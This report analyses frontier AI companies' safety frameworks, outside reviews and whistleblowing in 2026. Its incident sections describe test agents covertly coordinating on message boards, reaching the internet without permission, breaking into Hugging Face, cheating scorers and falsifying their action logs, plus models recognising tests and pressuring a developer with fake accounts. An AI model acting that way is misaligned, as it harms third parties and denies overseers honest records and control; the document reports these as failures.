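The reports have already worked as intended in one respect. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the August report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A company that published only test results for new models would have had less occasion to admit this. But Anthropic was wrong during those months about how well the classifiers were working, and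 they are among the few protections it promises to maintain whatever its competitors do.

The reports appear slowly compared with how fast models improve. Anthropic may publish a report up to 30 days after the date it describes, and must publish the next one within six months. Just before a new report comes out, the latest public assessment can therefore be seven months old, long enough for time horizons to grow three- or fourfold at the rates METR has recently measured. Anthropic partly fills this gap with shorter analyses of single models. It must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

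### The threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as especially serious because it could bring on every other danger sooner. It is also the threshold that models are publicly known to have come closest to crossing, so it shows how the method works when a model nears a threshold.

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic found it increasingly hard to show that its models fell short of this, first with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and then with Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the harm Opus 4.6 might do through sabotage, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.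 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the report, and Anthropic had supplied a revised version by 3 March. In effect, Anthropic was doing much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

Two weeks after the determination, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0. The new threshold would be met by a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. This could have meant either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. The difference is large because doubling research labour does not double progress.

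Under version 3.4, Anthropic can reach the threshold by either of two routes. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", for which all of the following must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate.
- It is plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
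- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's threshold previously defined the normal rate of progress as the average for 2018 to 2024. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. This measures AI's contribution better, because a speed-up from a new training method no longer counts. The new threshold is also harder to meet if progress had already quickened for other reasons, as it seems to have done when developers began to train reasoning models. The words "or expects" make it easier to meet, since they let Anthropic act before the evidence is complete.

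In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Besides the survey problems described earlier, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion mostly because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

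By August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was less confident because its models were now close to the maximum score on its best tests, which made those tests less useful. It estimated that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted text, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. In a review published on 5 November, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an article in the Future Shock newsletter, describes this disagreement and what happened next.

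The measurement is too imprecise for a sharp threshold at 2. METR's separate study of Anthropic's pace, published the same day, had error bars far wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2. The result also depends on how much of the speed-up people attribute to AI. By the time METR gave its opinion about 15 July, 16 weeks had passed and Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks, and it revised its account of the threshold in its filings with the US securities regulator.

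- **26 October.** In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after the event.
- **2 November.** In its first amendment, Anthropic admitted that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November.** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
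- **10 November.** In its second amendment, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Zinner, who quotes all four documents, points out that the last two are compatible, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or alongside its policy. Investors therefore learned of the most important determination yet made under the RSP from a revised paragraph about risks to the business. Anthropic may have disclosed it there because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a share offering, while the RSP is voluntary.

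Because the tests are weak, it is sensible for a company to base decisions on the models it expects to have. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, so a company that waits for them will always decide late. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than scores, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

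### What crossing the threshold required

The determination committed Anthropic to several projects. The company must complete ambitious research on securing its models against the best-resourced attackers. It must log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It must systematically examine its models for signs of bad goals. Its own staff must become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty program combined. It must report on all of this in Risk Reports, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

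Some of this work was under way or finished before 10 November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. It met the goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had built an automated system and compared the results with those of bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The design works best when, as here, the company starts work on safeguards before the threshold makes them compulsory.

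Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to slow down. The more demanding measures are in a separate column of recommendations for the industry. Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal and misuse its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could do great harm with them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures unilaterally.

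It is also unclear when some of the reporting duties begin. Outside review is compulsory for "highly capable" models, and a model counts as one if Anthropic concludes that the model itself has crossed the threshold. The 30-day deadline for a special analysis likewise depends on a model already being in use inside the company. A determination about future models does not clearly trigger either requirement, even though the threshold's own list of duties includes outside review. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) last updated its summary of the policy, on 2 December.

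One clause still requires Anthropic to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until the company can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition about competitors is very hard to meet while the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level. The clause therefore does not apply in a close race, when safety work is most likely to be rushed.

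The financial pressure against a pause has also grown. The November filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, compared with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Even so, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Press accounts of a further delay differ. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in training, whereas *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new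 advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents these as voluntary steps towards a law he would like to see, and still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic chose when to start and how long to wait, and nobody has grounds under the RSP to object if it stops these measures.

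### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The table compares those 2025 versions with version 3.4 of the RSP.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
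| Threshold for AI research | Progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of AI; or a model that could replace all research staff | "High": like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or a superhuman AI researcher | Progress substantially faster than in the past because of AI; or a model that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
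| Models used only internally | In Risk Reports if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier models | Significant agents, if they are a substantial advance in capability | Safety review of large-scale internal use at the AI research thresholds |
| Competitors | Strongest measures only if rivals match them or Anthropic clearly leads | Looser requirements possible if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Security measures worth much less unless the whole field adopts them |

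All three companies count a large speed-up of AI research as a threshold, but they set it at different points. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months, so a company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before reaching OpenAI's. But OpenAI attaches a stronger consequence to the Critical level, promising to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards, which is close to the original 2023 design. OpenAI's lower level has no measure of progress and depends on a comparison with a human assistant. That comparison is easier to imagine than to test, as was Anthropic's abandoned threshold based on a junior researcher.

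Coverage of internal models matters most for this threshold, because a model does AI research inside the company that built it. All three frameworks formally cover internal models, but each company decides which of its models are significant enough to be included.

The clauses about competitors make each company's promises depend partly on what its rivals do. OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. Before relaxing a requirement, the company must confirm that the danger has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Each clause is reasonable for a single company, but together they allow the least careful frontier developer to lower the standard for the others, and only someone with authority over all of them can prevent that.

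### Revision as response and as retreat

Frequent revision is desirable in rules about a fast-moving technology, and several of the RSP's changes were clear improvements. Readers found an ambiguity in the AI research threshold, and Anthropic fixed it in five weeks. The trustees gained the power to call for outside review and to approve the reviewers. When tests stopped producing clear results, Anthropic allowed itself to act on forecasts, and eight months after version 3.0 it declared a threshold met. This supports its argument about honesty, since a company facing a compulsory pause during a share offering might well have delayed that declaration.

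Anthropic has mostly weakened what a threshold obliges it to do. It doubled the interval between tests, narrowed the security standard just before the standard took effect, and made the affirmative case optional while it was struggling to show that it did not yet have to make one. It also removed the pause requirement before any model had triggered it. Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic did not remove protections already in place when it adopted version 3.0. But it weakened its promises about more dangerous models, and those promises are the reason for writing a framework in advance.

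Anthropic can therefore detect and report changes in risk faster than it could in 2023, but it has fewer obligations to act on them. Its procedure for revising the policy does little to prevent the company from weakening it further. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company may publish it on the day it takes effect. The same steps apply whether a revision makes the rules stricter or looser.

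## Testing, outside review and incident response

Under a safety framework, a developer can respond only to what has been measured. Its staff do most of the measuring, from the middle of training until long after release, and outside organisations take part for short periods. Frontier models now come out weeks apart, so a review that takes several months may describe a model its developer has already replaced.

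### From training to release

Developers start testing a model while it is still in training. When they look for dangerous abilities, they switch off some safeguards to find out the most the model could do. OpenAI, for example, measures hacking ability without the filters that stop its products from helping with attacks. It runs these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the model away from real systems.

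A model under test can be more dangerous than the finished product. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models' tendency to attack the computers around them in one hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

Next, employees begin to use the model for their own work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers a review process for this step. Internal use also serves as a test, sometimes a very informative one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July,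 the same day it found evidence that other OpenAI models had broken into another company.

Outside testers may have little time with a model before its release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran only a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a competition to train a small language model quickly. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the version that went into the system card.

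Reviews of a company's wider safety argument take much longer and often come after release. In March, METR published its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). That is reasonable evidence, but it could not have existed before release, when a warning would have been most useful.

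METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports. The table shows how old each assessment's subject was when METR published its findings.

| What METR assessed | Date of the evidence or report | METR published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 4 weeks |
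| Agents inside four companies | 16 March (end of study period) | 19 May | 9 weeks |
| Automated research, February Risk Report | February | 8 May | about 10 weeks or more |
| Misalignment, August Risk Report | 15 July | 20 October | 14 weeks |
| Automated research, August Risk Report | 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks |

Deeper access did not add much to the delay. METR based its misalignment review on a single document from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) could draw on its eleven weeks inside the company, yet it came out only 16 days later. Four of the later review's 16 weeks had passed before METR began work on it.

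### Saturated tests

METR's shortage of tasks that the newest models fail also affected its pre-release testing. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. It still misread subtle instructions at times, and on a separate research task it made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. Despite these errors, METR could not set an upper limit and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so.

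METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results fitted the trend from earlier models, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this judgment. Three months later, METR used information from Anthropic as one of its primary sources on Mythos 5.1. As tests saturate, an outside evaluator has to rely more on what the company chooses to tell it, which makes its independence less valuable.

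Writing very hard tests risks including tasks that nobody can complete. ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before July 2026. Those 198 tasks played a large part in that month's incident.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result may not reflect its ordinary behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran into this problem with Anthropic's models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, during an AISI test, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

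Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the test. If it came from training, the danger has fallen, but if the models recognised the test, the test has become worse at revealing the danger. In the limitations of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes.

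A model that thinks it is in a test can still do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An outside partner had built the tests. Getting models to behave well in tests is a separate problem from keeping the tests harmless, and developers have had trouble with both.

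### Internal use before outside review

Testing timed to a public release misses the period when only the developer has the model. On 15 July, Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which it used only internally. It was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, though weaker in some areas. The August Risk Report covered it, but outside reviewers did not publish their assessments until October and November.

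Some models are never released. OpenAI built the research model mainly responsible for the July incident for internal use, so even perfect pre-release checks would not have covered it. Problems can also appear before a model is finished and ready to test. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to this model, it found that complicated forms of cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on.

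In a pilot in February and March, METR tried to examine this hidden period directly. The pilot covered four companies at once, which a release-by-release approach would not do. But the study period lasted only four weeks, and the findings came out nine weeks after it ended.

### METR's review of the misalignment case

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued in eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It thought its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, and that there was very unlikely to be undiscovered, severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It added that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if some of these judgements were wrong.

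Anthropic based its claim that undiscovered misalignment was unlikely on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes that are adversarial by design, how it had trained these models, and its direct assessment of them. It considered each one enough to make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and all four together enough to make it "very unlikely". Combining evidence this way works only if the lines of evidence do not share a weakness. A model able to hide its aims during tests would undermine the direct assessment, and the evidence from past experience would be undermined too if earlier models had done the same.

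Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

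Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

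By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had released at least three newer models: Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed less than three weeks later. In the 14 weeks between the date the Risk Report describes and METR's review, time horizons would have grown by roughly 70% to 85% at the two rates METR estimated in 2026. The delay matters more than it would for most reviews, because limited ability was METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic. That reason stops applying as abilities improve, whereas a judgement based on good safeguards might carry over to the next model.

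### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without the internet. Instead, agents found ways to communicate through a shared internal server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model, but others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reconstructed the main events in a technical report. California sued the company over the incident in November.

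| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet without permission; around this time, an OpenAI team notices both the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
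| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the server; OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator-level control of it and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security breach |
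| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

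*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents that came across the board during the attack usually joined in quickly, though OpenAI found some that refused on ethical grounds.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how their tasks were scored. Many were stuck on impossible tasks, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. They had worked out how to produce the hidden codes by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

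Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, all small in scale. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But investigators rely on the same records, so more thorough falsification could make a future incident much harder to reconstruct.

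The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. They could explain what the agents did, but had no mandate to ask why OpenAI had taken so long to stop them. According to The Decoder, METR has said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, because investigators would need to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies deal with the causes.

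### What set the pace

OpenAI took about two weeks to detect the problem. The first note appeared on 12 May, and a team saw the message board in use around 26 May. OpenAI took another eight weeks to understand what this meant. Staff received an alert on 27 June and traced it to the right test, but let the test continue. Even after the server failed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were communicating on a large scale. OpenAI concedes that some early signs should have triggered an earlier response, though it says this is clearer in hindsight.

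Once OpenAI saw the danger, it moved quickly. It began to stop the tests on the day of the 19 July alert and told the public two days later. Shutting down every known version of the research model's family took ten days. OpenAI published the full technical report five weeks after the first announcement, while it was still rebuilding its research systems.

The agents worked much faster and were back on the internet within a day of OpenAI resuming the tests. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers about 30 hours after one of them found leaked login details for the company. OpenAI did not learn that its own models were responsible until nine days later. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

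People at OpenAI already had the most important facts in May and June, but the company was slow to assess them, so better detection alone would not have solved this. No clear rule required staff who saw the signs to pass them on, or specified who could stop a test. Hugging Face, which had less information about the agents but more reason to worry about them, announced the breach before OpenAI had recognised its part in it. By 29 July, Hugging Face had also published a 23-page account, with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its own full account four weeks later.

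### Halts and new rules

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use internet tools, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

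These halts were partial. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The experts it consulted estimated that the computing power used in the investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI said that the wider changes had come at "great cost" and delayed its research.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government about its plan to delay the release, and that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing a model because of hacking risks. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra before the end of September,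 less than eight weeks after the determination.

OpenAI told Axios that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. This was accurate but incomplete. OpenAI disclosed later that month that an unreleased model from the same family, with different training in its final stages, had taken part in the separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

OpenAI did not monitor its models' reasoning during the July tests, but it now does so in all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. Skipping it saves money, which is a reason to doubt that every developer will monitor voluntarily.

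The new rule for responding to alerts deals more directly with what went wrong in June. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the company meets both targets, a dangerous run will stop within about an hour of detection. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, so an hour would have been fast enough.

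Under the new rule, staff who are unsure need a reason to continue, whereas in June the test went on because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The monitoring system gives an alert the highest priority when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, so responders decide only whether the alert is false. The rule therefore depends on the system detecting the danger. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. Nobody outside the company has yet reported on how well the rule works in a real emergency.

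### Incidents that came to light late

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach within a day of making the connection, but by then Hugging Face had already gone public. It seems to have been slower in another case, where no victim had spoken first. OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board (Moody, 2026). Some of their edits date from 26 May, when they began to imitate an administrator's account. The case became public only in early September, though OpenAI seems to have known about it for months.

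Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own records for similar incidents and, on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, disclosed three of the four cases of unauthorised access by Claude. In a letter to Congress explaining the incidents, it blamed the configuration error and played down the idea that the models had bad aims. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the letter among the complaints of the critic Nathan Calvin and notes that Anthropic later backed away from it. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

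The remaining case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, before Anthropic released the model and before METR reviewed its potential for sabotage. Neither the release decision nor the review could take the incident into account, because it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant transcripts, and the company found them in August only because it was gathering material for an outside review by METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

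## Employee voice

People who work at a frontier AI company see it all year, while outside reviewers usually see it for a few weeks, on terms the company sets. Employees use new models before anyone else, watch training runs that no outsider tests, and know which checks a team skipped to meet a deadline.

In 2026, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report that members of Congress later cited. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports the lawmakers' complaint that OpenAI left these warnings out of its 31 August reply to their earlier questions.

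In this case, staff detected the problem early, and decision-makers caused the delay. One case can't show how reliable staff warnings are in general, because newspapers rarely report the ones that don't come true.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of what unhappy members of an organisation can do. They can leave (exit) or try to change things by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes people put off leaving and gives them more reason to speak. A believable threat to leave makes managers listen. But where leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

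When safety researchers publicly leave an AI company, they draw attention to a danger, but fewer people remain inside to object the next time. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several people who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left within about a week in February 2026.

Hirschman also pointed out that some exits are incomplete. Parents who move their children to a private school still live in a society that the public schools help to shape. Similarly, a researcher who quits an AI company over safety is still affected by what it builds, and so has a reason to keep speaking out after leaving.

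### Where staff can take a concern

| Channel | Who hears the concern | What they can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or safety team | Colleagues and executives | Stop or change the work | Within hours, if they agree |
| Anonymous internal report | An officer the company has chosen | Investigate and correct | Monthly updates to the sender under California law |
| Board | Directors | Overrule or replace executives | At least quarterly reports under California law |
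| Regulator | California's attorney general, a US federal authority or the EU's AI Office | Investigate, and act on breaches of law | EU feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases |
| Press | Reporters, then the public | Put the company under public pressure | Days to months |
| Joint public letter | Governments, companies and the public | Nothing they are bound to do | Attention within a day, action uncertain |
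| Resignation | Managers, and the public if the person speaks out | Replace the person or respond to the reasons | At once for the person, uncertain for the company |

A manager can act fastest on an employee's concern but is often also responsible for meeting the release date. An anonymous report withholds the sender's name, but in a small team the details may reveal who sent it.

Directors can overrule managers, but they may learn of employees' concerns late. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to share employees' disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Companies can share them sooner, but a concern that just missed one quarterly update could take 13 weeks to reach directors. A company that releases a model every six weeks would have released two more by then. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board around 26 May. If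 directors received only quarterly updates, they might not have learned of it until late August, six weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Regulators may take even longer. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* puts the EU's time limits for feedback at three to six months. Models' time horizons would more than double within six months at the pace METR has recently measured.

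Press coverage can help employees where the law does little. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreement, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). That contract was easy for reporters to explain, but evidence of a technical danger is harder to explain and usually confidential.

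In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that their confidentiality agreements were too sweeping to let them speak publicly about the risks. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect reports of lawbreaking and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using contracts to block criticism about risk, to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

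Employees can reach a large audience by resigning, but they can do so only once. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, gave up his shares, and wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

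### Reporting inside the companies

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the RSP. The company has published the policy behind the anonymous channel. It released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

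AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, analysed the policy when Anthropic first published it. Staff could report through NAVEX, an outside platform that also seemed to be open to research partners and evaluators. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the person in charge of carrying out the RSP also receives complaints that the company has not followed it.

The channel covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote. When Anthropic weakened its promises in February 2026, it also reduced what staff could report as a breach. Under the old policy, an employee who thought the company was training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could report a breach of its commitment to pause. The same employee would now have to identify a different broken promise.

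OpenAI published its own policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over Kokotajlo's shares. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to offer an anonymous reporting channel and to tell the relevant employees about their rights. But the law's whistleblower section does not require companies to publish their procedures, so outsiders cannot easily compare them.

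### The firings at OpenAI

Staff judge a reporting policy partly by what happens to colleagues who speak up. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the company's account and Korbak's. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job.

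According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three outsiders who investigated the incident. The fired researchers deny passing any confidential material to outsiders.

The timing made the firings look worse. OpenAI fired the three employees two days after the White House announced an accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

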